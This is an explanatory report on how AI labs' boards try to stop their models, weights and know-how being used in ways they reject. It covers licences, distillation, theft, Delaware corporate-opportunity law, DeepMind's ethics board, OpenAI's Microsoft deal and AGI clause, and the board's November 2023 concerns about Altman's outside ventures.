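# How AI Labs Try to Stop Their Technology Being Used in Ways Their Boards Reject

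## How a lab's technology can come to be used against its board's wishes

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models. A lab's technology can be used for purposes its directors would have refused, whether in a partner's products, in an executive's other business or at a rival that hired the lab's staff. The concern became public in November 2023, when the press reported that OpenAI's directors had been asking how the outside ventures of its chief executive, Sam Altman, might use the company's technology.

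A lab's board is the group of directors with legal authority over it. Some labs are nonprofits, some are ordinary companies, and others are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies legally required to balance their shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

### What can move

Finished products, weights and know-how can all leave a lab, and the lab's chances of getting them back are very different in each case.

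Finished products are the easiest to control. Most customers have only hosted access, which means they send requests over a network and receive answers while the model stays on servers run by the lab or its cloud partner. The lab can log requests, block some of them and close accounts, though it may need the partner's cooperation if the partner runs the servers. A customer who loses access keeps only the text or code the model has already produced.

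A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, adds that the holder can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for a new purpose, without paying for any research. Copying leaves the original file unchanged, so thieves could take and misuse weights without anyone noticing, as the trade publication SecurityWeek points out. The lab also cannot recall a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose developers publish the weights, makes this point about public releases and warns that users can get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. A private licensee with the file on its own machines has the same technical freedom, and only its contract restricts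 it.

Know-how means training methods, code and experience, some of which exists only in people's heads. A single training recipe may exist as a program, in an internal memo and in its developers' memories, so a spy could get it by copying code, stealing a document or striking up a conversation. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak easily. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that an insight like the attention mechanism, the idea at the heart of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

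Stolen know-how is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the recipient still needs computing power, data and engineers, but it carries over from one generation of models to the next. According to the RAND study, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a lab's methods can substitute for a great deal of hardware. Some methods become outdated within weeks and others only after years. Until then, the lab can forbid a former employee to use what they know, but it cannot take the knowledge back, and it can object only to uses it finds out about. Someone who studies a model's weights can also work out some of the methods that produced it.

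### The routes

Technology can reach a use that the board would refuse in at least six ways.

- A partner's licence. An investor or cloud company obtains permission to use the lab's technology. Model rights cover finished models and products, while research rights let the partner see the confidential methods used to develop them. The partner may then do anything the contract does not rule out, including things nobody had in mind at signing.
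- An executive's affiliated venture. This is a separate company in which the lab, or one of its executives or directors, has a stake. If the executive's company buys from the lab, that is a related-party deal, and the same person may have an interest on both sides of it.
- Departing staff. They take what they remember to a competitor or a start-up, and occasionally they take files.
- A customer or government. It may break the lab's usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with the models, or refuse to accept those rules in the first place.
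- Distillation. This means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Labs do it themselves to make cheaper versions of their models. An outsider can try it through ordinary hosted access, and then owns a set of weights that the lab cannot switch off.
- Theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 ways to get at a lab's know-how. The experts they consulted thought that spying through people, and exploiting weak procedures, was highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

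### Three meanings of "unacceptable"

A board's reason for objecting to a use largely determines who can do something about it.

Some uses are unlawful, such as fraud or breaking into computers. Police, regulators and courts can act against the user whatever the lab thinks. The directors have no discretion here either. *The Delaware Way*, a guide that the state of Delaware publishes to its corporate law, explains that a director cannot cause a company to break the law in order to make a profit. (Delaware's rules matter because OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations.)

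Other uses breach a contract, as when a customer ignores the usage policy or a former engineer violates a confidentiality agreement. The lab has to detect the breach itself and then close the account or sue. It can enforce the contract only against those who signed it, so it has no contract claim against a company that obtains a distilled copy third-hand.

The hard case is a use that is lawful and breaks no contract but still conflicts with the lab's stated mission. For example, a partner with a broad licence might build an AI companion designed to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible, with no objection from regulators and no licence term against it. A state attorney general can sue a charity that abandons its purpose, but that suit would be against the lab, not the partner. The board would have only its own powers left, and the time to use them was before the lab signed the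 licence. Directors can reduce the number of such cases by writing the mission into the lab's contracts, so that a use they dislike becomes a breach, but they need to foresee the use and have enough bargaining power to insist on the terms.

### What a board can do, and what it has to know

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* places a company's business and affairs under the direction of its board, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. In practice, a board can approve a licence, reject it or demand different terms. It can also set the usage policy and the rules on executives' conflicts of interest, and dismiss the chief executive.

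Courts seldom interfere with such decisions. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess directors who acted with care and in good faith, provided most of them had no conflicting interest, even if their decision proves unwise. The rule covers decisions to turn down money. But how far a board can go on grounds of mission alone depends on the kind of lab. *The Delaware Way* says directors owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, so the board of an ordinary company does best to justify a refusal by the company's long-term interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh its public purpose alongside profit, and directors of a nonprofit are there to serve its mission.

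A board cannot use these powers against a deal it has not heard about. Directors learn most of what they know from the executives they supervise, and the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. Directors should read such reports critically, but courts generally find a breach of the duty of care only where directors were grossly negligent. Directors must also make a good-faith effort to monitor whether management obeys the regulations that apply to the business. *The Delaware Way* mentions no similar duty to find out whether outsiders are using the company's products in keeping with its mission, so a board that wants to know has to set up the reporting itself. OpenAI's directors gave this kind of problem as their reason for dismissing Altman in November 2023, alleging that he had not been "consistently candid" in his communications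 (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*).

### Loyalty and corporate opportunity

Delaware law limits what executives who have their own businesses can do. The duty of loyalty requires directors and officers to put the company's interests ahead of their own, and profiting from confidential company information is a standard example of a breach.

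The corporate opportunity doctrine applies that duty to new business. In *Broz v. Cellular Info. Systems, Inc.* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court said that an officer or director may not take an opportunity if the company can afford it, it falls within the company's line of business, the company has an interest or expectancy in it, and taking it would conflict with their duties to the company. Judges weigh these factors together, and none is decisive alone. The court also held that an executive does not always have to offer the opportunity to the board first, although doing so can shield them from liability.

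The classic case is *Guth v. Loft, Inc* (1939), decided by the Delaware Supreme Court. Charles Guth was president of Loft, a company whose stores had soda fountains. In 1931 he accepted an offer to acquire the Pepsi-Cola formula and trademark for himself, then built the business with Loft's money and staff. Guth had chosen Loft's directors, who in the court's words "either wilfully or negligently allowed Guth absolute freedom of action". The court imposed a constructive trust, which means it treated Guth's interest in Pepsi as Loft's property.

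These rules do not necessarily give a lab's board a veto over related-party deals. Under the Delaware Code, nobody can challenge a deal with an officer's other company merely because of the conflict if informed, disinterested directors or stockholders approved it, or if it was fair to the company. Stricter conditions apply when the officer also controls the company. A chief executive who sold the lab's services to their own start-up at a market price, without telling the board, might therefore have a good defence. But the statute still allows challenges to deals that violate the company's charter or bylaws, so a lab can give its directors a veto by writing one into either document.

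Loyalty law protects the company against losing money or business to its own people. An executive who discloses everything and pays a fair price for the technology has complied with the law, no matter how much harm the technology later does.

### An invented example: the chief executive's robotics company

Suppose a lab's board has decided that the lab's models should never control machines that use force on people. The chief executive starts a robotics company to build warehouse robots and wants the lab's best model for them. A year later, the robotics company wins a lawful contract for security robots that can restrain intruders.

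With hosted access, the robotics company looks like any other customer, and the board may not learn of the account unless the lab has a rule that flags executives' ventures. If it does, the directors can refuse the account, or allow it on condition that the robots never use force. If they later learn of the security contract, they can have the lab close the account, and the robots will stop receiving answers from the model. The robotics company would still have the data it has collected and, if it has secretly distilled the model, a substitute for it.

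The board is more likely to notice a licence that includes the model's weights. The chief executive has a good engineering reason to want one, because robots must react quickly and keep working when the network fails. Lawyers draft the contract, the two companies agree on a price, and an executive who wants the protection of approval by disinterested directors will bring the deal to the board. The directors can then refuse it or insist that the contract ban the use of force. Once the weights are delivered, they can reverse very little. The lab may have the right to end the licence and demand deletion, but it would struggle to confirm that every copy was gone. If the contract doesn't mention force, using the security robots to apply it wouldn't breach the contract.

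Suppose the board refuses both, and five of the lab's engineers resign to join the robotics company. The directors might notice the departures in a staffing report without learning who did the recruiting. They cannot refuse the resignations, but they can forbid the chief executive to recruit from the lab, hold the engineers to their confidentiality agreements and sue for the return of any files. The lab cannot recover what the engineers remember, and their new employer has some freedom to ask about it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) describes a federal judge's dismissal of a suit in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal secrets. The judge held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. The lab has a clearer claim if engineers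 work on the robots while still on its payroll. The online casebook H2O's *Guth v. Loft* notes that there was little question that Guth had to compensate Loft for the staff and funds he used.

Informal advice leaves the least trace. If the chief executive tells the robotics team over dinner which training methods the lab tried and which of them worked, the board sees no contract, invoice or resignation. It can ban such conversations in advance through a general conflict policy, but it cannot undo one that has taken place. If the facts came out, a court might still strip the chief executive of any gains, since the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Guth* that this remedy does not depend on injury to the company. The court might not award damages, however. Delaware Litigation (2012), a site that covers the state's corporate cases, reported a case in which a director breached the duty of loyalty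 by leaking data but the court found no proven damages.

The lab could also claim that the robotics company was its own opportunity from the start. If it had been planning to build robots and could afford to, it would have a fair case under the *Broz* factors, and a trust over the chief executive's shares might give it enough control to cancel the security contract. Loyalty law would then stop the use itself, but only through ownership. The lab's claim would be much weaker if it had never considered robots, and it would probably have no claim if it had formally renounced its interest in robotics ventures, as the Delaware Code allows.

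Tesla North's *Elon Musk Scores Major Win as Delaware Court Tosses Massive Tesla Lawsuits* (2026) summarises shareholders' claims that Musk redirected Tesla's money and staff to his other companies, including xAI, while Tesla's board did nothing to stop him. A Delaware judge dismissed the cases in April 2026 without ruling on those claims, because a Tesla bylaw requires such suits to be brought in Texas. The investors appealed in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026).

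## 2014 to early 2023: founding promises and the first licence to Microsoft

Before taking a large technology company's money, the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI both tried to settle what that company could do with their work. DeepMind relied on an ethics board that its buyer promised to create, while OpenAI relied on a public charter and a clause in its contract with Microsoft.

### DeepMind's terms with Google

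Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to The Guardian, Google agreed as part of the purchase to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of the technology. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told the newspaper in 2017 that Google's offer had not been the best in purely financial terms, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the board, though he said he had not been privy to the negotiations. He feared that selling control of powerful AI to the highest bidder could lead to an arms race in autonomous weapons.

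Neither company has published the terms. The public learned of the board only through a leak to a technology news site, and DeepMind's senior staff later confirmed its existence. For three years DeepMind refused to tell The Guardian who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had formally met. The newspaper got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive, said the company had convened the board, the board's business was confidential and its main purpose for the time being was to educate its members. A year later a spokesperson explained that DeepMind wanted independent experts from other fields, who would need time to learn about AI.

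DeepMind was more open about a separate board for its health projects, which included work with British hospitals. It named the members, among them the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. They were unpaid, could speak publicly about what they saw and planned to issue a statement every year. No comparable information is public about the main board, so outsiders cannot tell whether it could block a use of DeepMind's technology or only comment on one. Tallinn thought the main board's job was to "oversee and consult", which could mean either. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the secrecy, saying that the board's work was long-term and that doing it well mattered more than doing it quickly. He also said he could think of no other small group that had set up a mechanism, when a large company bought it, to keep the buyer's use of its inventions ethical.

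Google now owned DeepMind, and an owner can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, whatever powers the ethics board had. DeepMind's managers spent years trying to change this. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of May 2021 that they had sought an independent legal structure for their sensitive research. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing the same report, says the options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. A nonprofit form might have given DeepMind directors with a duty to its mission. A spin-out would have brought in other owners, although Google could still have kept a controlling share.

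Google called off the talks, and DeepMind told its staff so in late April 2021. Singh wrote that an ethics board consisting mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Such a board can catch a use that Google's management would also dislike, but it is a much weaker check on a use that management wants, because most of its members work for the company that would profit. This account comes from a single newspaper report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

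Google then merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. Alba and Love (2023), in *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, described the merger as an attempt to keep up in the AI race. Without a separate legal structure, the founders' say over how Google uses their research depends largely on their jobs there. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He may well keep a great deal of influence, but no published agreement guarantees it.

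### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Distrust of Google also helped to create OpenAI. Altman won Elon Musk's backing by arguing that Google should not be the company to develop advanced AI, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger thezvi summarises and quotes in *OpenAI #16*. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and its articles of incorporation made benefiting humanity a legal duty. The founders worried about an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most work better than people can. Early documents from Musk's later lawsuit indicate that he largely drafted the mission, and that his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever feared he would have too much control, according to techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman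 openai trial* (2026).

In OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit, its executives discussed a scheme, known internally as the "countries plan", to get national governments to bid against one another to fund the lab. Jack Clark, then the policy director, told The New Yorker that Brockman wanted to create a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country would find it dangerous not to pay. Page Hedley, an adviser at the time, recalled the premise as selling a potentially catastrophic technology to Vladimir Putin. Executives raised the plan with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he never meant it seriously. If Hedley is right that Altman feared losing staff more than the plan's consequences, the employees were a more effective check than the nonprofit's legal purpose.

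In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The reasoning was that labs in a close race have little time for safety work, so a lab that is behind can do the most good by dropping out and helping the leader. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements. People at OpenAI called the promise "merge and assist". The technology newsletter Tech Brew summarises The New Yorker's account of it as a duty to donate OpenAI's resources to the rival.

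OpenAI's own directors would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI for the promise to apply. They could easily decide that it wasn't, since the alternative was to give up their own company. The Charter was also a public statement of principles, so a rival that wanted OpenAI's help would have had no contract to enforce. But in 2018 the nonprofit's directors could have kept the promise without an investor's permission.

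### What Microsoft got in 2019

Most of the detailed evidence about Microsoft's first investment comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in that case. The emails and memos from the time are the best evidence, although Musk's side selected the exhibits to support his claims. Testimony is less reliable on details because the witnesses were recalling events from years before and often had an interest in the result.

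OpenAI's need for computing power put it in a weak bargaining position. In August 2016 Altman told Musk by email that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft over three years, which would let OpenAI move from Amazon's cloud. A year later OpenAI made a far larger request, for a project that needed 10,000 servers. Microsoft's cloud executives turned it down because of the cost, and OpenAI went to Google for that project. By early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was complaining that OpenAI treated his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (GPUs are the chips that labs use to train AI models).

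Scott also saw the conflict with OpenAI's founding promises. When he heard in March 2018 that the lab planned a commercial arm, he wrote to colleagues that he wondered whether its big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's case later raised the question of what Microsoft knew. In January 2026 the judge left a jury to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its responsibilities to donors, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported, so the verdict did not settle whether the deal had betrayed the charity's purpose.

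Microsoft reconsidered because of Google's progress. In June 2019 Scott told chief executive Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he compared the two companies' ability to train models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, according to Nadella's deposition, but Nadella and Scott preferred OpenAI's research on language models.

OpenAI had meanwhile created a company under the nonprofit that could pay investors returns up to a fixed limit. Holden Karnofsky, one of the directors, objected that the new structure undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time cited by The New Yorker, he voted against it, but the minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

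Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. Bass (2019), in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*, reported the deal on 22 July. A cap on profits was supposed to protect OpenAI's mission. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, an unsigned digest of the court papers, puts the cap at $20 billion, or twenty times the investment. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to earn far more from cloud revenue anyway.

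In return for its money, Microsoft obtained four things that affect who controls OpenAI's technology.

- **Exclusive cloud supply.** OpenAI would rely on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The company that licensed the models would therefore also run the computers that OpenAI needed to develop them.
- **A commercial licence.** Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in its own products. In its July 2019 announcement, which Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes in a history of the contract, OpenAI described what it would license as "pre-AGI technologies".
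- **The AGI clause.** If OpenAI's board decided that the lab had reached AGI, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to later models.
- **Approval rights over "Major Decisions".** An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 includes in this category changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution.

Nadella defended the bargain in court in May 2026, testifying that Microsoft's investments, which totalled $13 billion under a series of licensing agreements since 2019, had helped OpenAI to pursue its nonprofit mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). He said that Microsoft had taken the risk when nobody else would. Microsoft's rejection of the 2017 request makes it look less like a patient sponsor, but the emails support his account of how doubtful the investment looked in 2019.

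### The original AGI clause

The 36-page contract of 2019 became public as a trial exhibit in 2026. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI had used nearly the same words in its Charter. The definition sets no test and leaves open which work counts, what "most" means and whether a system must do the work or merely be able to. Because OpenAI's board decided whether a system met the definition, the vagueness favoured the board.

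The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. OpenAI therefore gained a strong power with little resistance, but had to concede more to keep it as the models improved. In the contract changes of October 2025, OpenAI accepted that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and extended Microsoft's rights to models through 2032 whether or not AGI had arrived.

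Even in its original form, the clause was suited to preventing a company from owning AGI but gave the directors little power to refuse particular uses, because it depended on what a model was capable of. Suppose that in 2021 Microsoft had wanted to put an OpenAI model into a lawful product that the directors considered harmful. They could not have used the clause to stop it, because no director could have honestly called the models of 2021 AGI. Even if they could have invoked it, doing so would have cut Microsoft off entirely rather than blocking one product, and Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and most of its money.

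Musk, who was outside the agreement, asked a court to apply the clause. *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (legalpdf, 2024) describes his request for a ruling on whether Microsoft's licence was valid and, if it was, whether GPT-4 and several later models were AGI and so fell outside it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did well on many professional examinations but could not work autonomously for long, so it does not easily fit the contract's definition of AGI.

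### How Microsoft's 85% became a veto

OpenAI's partnership agreement required approval of any Major Decision by a majority of the limited partners, the investors who put in money without managing the business. The agreement measured that majority by the amount contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total.

A Major Decision, such as a merger, needed more than 50% of the investors' votes. Microsoft held 85%, so no Major Decision could pass without its support, and the other investors' combined 15% could not change the result.

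If Microsoft's full $1 billion made up the 85%, the limited partners had contributed about $1.18 billion in total ($1 billion divided by 0.85), including about $176 million from the other investors. Those investors would have had to contribute more than $1 billion, nearly six times as much, to outvote Microsoft. In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. If all of that money counted in the same way, the other investors would have needed more than $3 billion.

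Microsoft could use its approval rights only to block decisions, such as a merger, that OpenAI's leadership had proposed. It had no seat on the board, and Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified in a deposition that the company had "zero voting rights". He also testified that the approval rights covered OpenAI's 2025 conversion into a public benefit corporation, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement for its largest structural change since 2019.

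### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and is now chief executive of its rival Anthropic, said of the veto that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". According to The New Yorker, which drew on more than 200 pages of his notes, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the Microsoft negotiations. The top demand was to preserve the merge-and-assist promise, and Altman agreed to it. In June 2019, with the deal about to close, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger.

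Amodei says that he confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. He says he then read it aloud and eventually had another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman told The New Yorker that he does not remember this. There is no competing account of the conversation, but Amodei's has no independent support, and he has run a competitor since leaving OpenAI in 2020. He was right about the provision itself, as the internal memo in the court record, also dated June 2019, lists mergers among the decisions that needed Microsoft's approval.

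The veto did not necessarily undo the Charter's promise, because OpenAI could have assisted a rival in many ways other than a merger. The table below applies the memo's categories to the main forms of assistance. Those categories may not be complete, so a "no" means only that the action does not fall under any of them.

| What OpenAI might have done | A "Major Decision"? | Other ways Microsoft could have got in the way |
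|---|---|---|
| Merge with the rival | Yes, as a merger | None needed |
| Close the company and hand over what was left | Yes, as a dissolution | None needed |
| Move its research into a joint company with the rival | Probably, as a change of structure | Its licence to the technology |
| Stop training competing models | No | Refusing to invest again |
| Share safety research | No | Few, unless the work was confidential to both companies |
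| Encourage staff to join the rival | No | Hiring the staff itself |
| Give the rival computing power | No | The power came from Microsoft's own cloud |
| Give the rival a model's weights | No | Any exclusive rights it held over the model |

So OpenAI's directors could still have stopped competing, as the first half of the promise required, without anyone's consent. They could also have given a good deal of help. If "eighty per cent" means the share of forms of assistance that the veto covered, it looks too high.

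Amodei's case is stronger if the forms are judged by how much they would achieve. A merger would put both labs' models, staff and computers under one management and permanently remove a competitor. Engineers who are merely encouraged to join the rival might go to a third lab instead, and OpenAI's investors would still own a company with good reason to start racing again. Microsoft was also most likely to refuse a merger in the situation that the Charter described. In 2019 an obvious candidate for a project ahead of OpenAI was DeepMind, which belonged to Google. Microsoft would have had to approve giving its new partner to Google, when Scott had urged the investment because he feared that Microsoft was falling behind Google.

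In Microsoft's defence, investors commonly ask for a say over mergers, because otherwise managers could give away the company the investors had just paid for. Microsoft might have agreed to a merger on good terms if the alternative was a stake in the lab that came second. But Amodei had asked for a promise that OpenAI could keep by itself, and after the deal OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to carry out the fullest form of that promise, a merger.

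The licence weakened the promise in another way, because the Charter did not bind Microsoft. If OpenAI had stopped competing, Microsoft would still have had its licence to OpenAI's existing technology and could have kept selling products based on it. The AGI clause would not have prevented this, because it depended on OpenAI's board declaring AGI, and in this scenario the rival would be the one about to reach it.

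OpenAI has not carried out the promise. In June 2025 Altman wrote of superintelligence that "the takeoff has started". Farrow and Marantz suggest that, under the Charter, this was arguably when OpenAI might start working with other companies rather than against them.

### The licence in use, 2020 to early 2023

In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had introduced that year. Other customers could still use GPT-3 through OpenAI's hosted service, but they could not get the underlying model. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, wrote on Twitter that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured the lab. In October 2020, according to internal notes cited in a court order, Microsoft executives discussed the perception that the company was "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella said they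 should give some thought to Musk's view.

OpenAI's emails show how eager it was to please Microsoft. During the talks over the 2021 investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he was happy to "move significantly from the term sheet" and preferred "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The companies closed the deal in March 2021 but did not disclose it until January 2023. By 2022 the goal cited most often inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue, according to notes that Mira Murati, then a vice-president, made at the time. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach it to keep Microsoft's investment coming. A lab that depends on an investor in this way can still object to how the investor uses its models, but it risks losing funding if it does.

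OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new models and features before release. It was the closest the partnership came to controlling individual uses of the technology. Its known failures were reported in the press and are less well documented than the terms of the 2019 deal.

Microsoft once used an OpenAI model without the board's approval. It tested GPT-4 in India before OpenAI had released the model, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The New Yorker reported instead that Microsoft released "an early version of ChatGPT" in India without completing a required safety review. According to both accounts, Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, found out after a board meeting that had included many hours of briefing from Altman, when an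 employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the incident "just was kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft already had the model and evidently needed no technical help from OpenAI to test it on users. The joint board could complain afterwards, as could OpenAI's directors if they had known, but ending the partnership over a test would have meant losing OpenAI's cloud supplier. A smaller contractual penalty, such as a temporary loss of access to new models, would have been much easier to use. The effects of the test were also hard to reverse. thezvi argues that it permanently introduced "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's chatbot, into the training data of later models.

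In the other case, OpenAI's directors received false information about what the joint board had decided. In the winter of 2022 Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to Hagey. The joint board may have done its job well, since it had withheld approval from the other two. But OpenAI's directors relied on Altman, the chief executive, to report its decisions, when they could have asked the joint board to send them its decisions directly.

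Sworn testimony suggests the same weakness in an episode unrelated to Microsoft's licence. Toner and McCauley testified that they had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. According to a court filing, Altman described the launch as a research preview of existing technology and said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about that particular release.

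These gaps in the directors' knowledge contributed to the distrust behind Altman's dismissal a year later. They also came while OpenAI was negotiating a new investment from Microsoft. The talks had begun in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft put in $10 billion in January 2023. Had the directors known that Microsoft had bypassed the joint safety board, they could have asked for stricter terms before accepting the money.

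## November 2023: OpenAI's board and its chief executive's outside ventures

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held the other two seats. The directors announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Over the following days, reporters learned that the directors had also been uneasy about the companies Altman was trying to set up outside OpenAI.

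### What the press reported

The reported concern about OpenAI's technology comes from one sentence in The Wall Street Journal. In *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Wild Ouster From OpenAI*, Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin (2023) wrote that Altman's growing list of outside AI ventures had complicated matters, because directors wondered "how OpenAI's technology or intellectual property could be used". The reporters, who had interviewed more than a dozen insiders and people around the company, did not name a venture, director or technology in that sentence. Just before it, they cited people familiar with the board's thinking, who said that no single incident had led to the dismissal and described a slow loss of trust.

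On the day of the dismissal, Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023) cited a person with direct knowledge of the matter, who said that Sutskever and his allies on the board disliked Altman's use of OpenAI's name to raise money. They also feared that the new businesses "might not share the same governance model as OpenAI". The Japan Times (2023) carried a shorter, more cautious version of the story, which said Altman's ambitions "may have" played a role.

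The governance model mattered because a chip or device company with ordinary investors would have had its own directors, with no duty to OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Those directors would have decided what to do with any OpenAI technology that reached the company. The two reports therefore fit together, but neither team of reporters wrote that OpenAI's directors feared a particular transfer. Bloomberg's source mentioned fundraising and governance but not intellectual property.

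### The ventures

Altman's largest plan was a chip company, code-named Tigris. He travelled to the Middle East to raise money for it in the weeks before his dismissal, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East*, which carried Bloomberg's reporting. Tigris was to make tensor processing units, chips specialised for AI, and compete with Nvidia, the dominant supplier. To fund Tigris and a second venture, Altman sought tens of billions of dollars from investors including the Japanese group SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor. He had not yet formed the chip company, and the talks were at an early stage.

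Tigris would have gained a great deal from OpenAI's know-how, but little from its models' weights. A chip designer wants to know which calculations a model spends most of its time on, how much memory it needs and how the next models will differ. Chips take years to develop, so plans for future models are the most valuable information, and labs guard them closely. If Tigris had designed a chip around this knowledge, any buyer would have benefited, including OpenAI's competitors. But large customers routinely tell chip suppliers what they need, and OpenAI could have given Tigris a list of requirements under a confidentiality agreement without revealing how it trains its models.

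The directors evidently knew about the fundraising in outline, since Bloomberg's source described their objections to it. Their complaint about OpenAI's name also had some basis. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and SoftBank and other investors who had hoped to buy some ended up on a waiting list. Meanwhile, Altman urged investors to consider his new ventures, two people told Bloomberg. OpenAI probably lost no money as a result, because it had more willing buyers than it needed, but Altman was using demand for its shares to promote businesses it would not control.

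The second venture was an AI device that Altman was developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. Altman was seeking a multibillion-dollar investment in it from SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son. The device would probably have depended on OpenAI more directly than Tigris, because it would have needed a model. OpenAI could have cut off the device's access to a model hosted on OpenAI's servers. If the model had run on the device itself, every buyer would have had a copy of the weights, although probably those of a small model. The press described fundraising for the device in November 2023 but mentioned no licence from OpenAI, so the board may not yet have had a contract to examine.

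The OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies, was already operating. It carried the lab's name, but Altman legally owned it. A lab's fund can give start-ups technology as well as money, such as early access to new models, so whoever controls the fund can influence which companies get a head start. In May 2026, Altman testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had never received any money from the fund, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge. He said he had been its general partner, the person who manages a fund, only temporarily. He also said that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that giving the role to anyone else would have had bad tax consequences.

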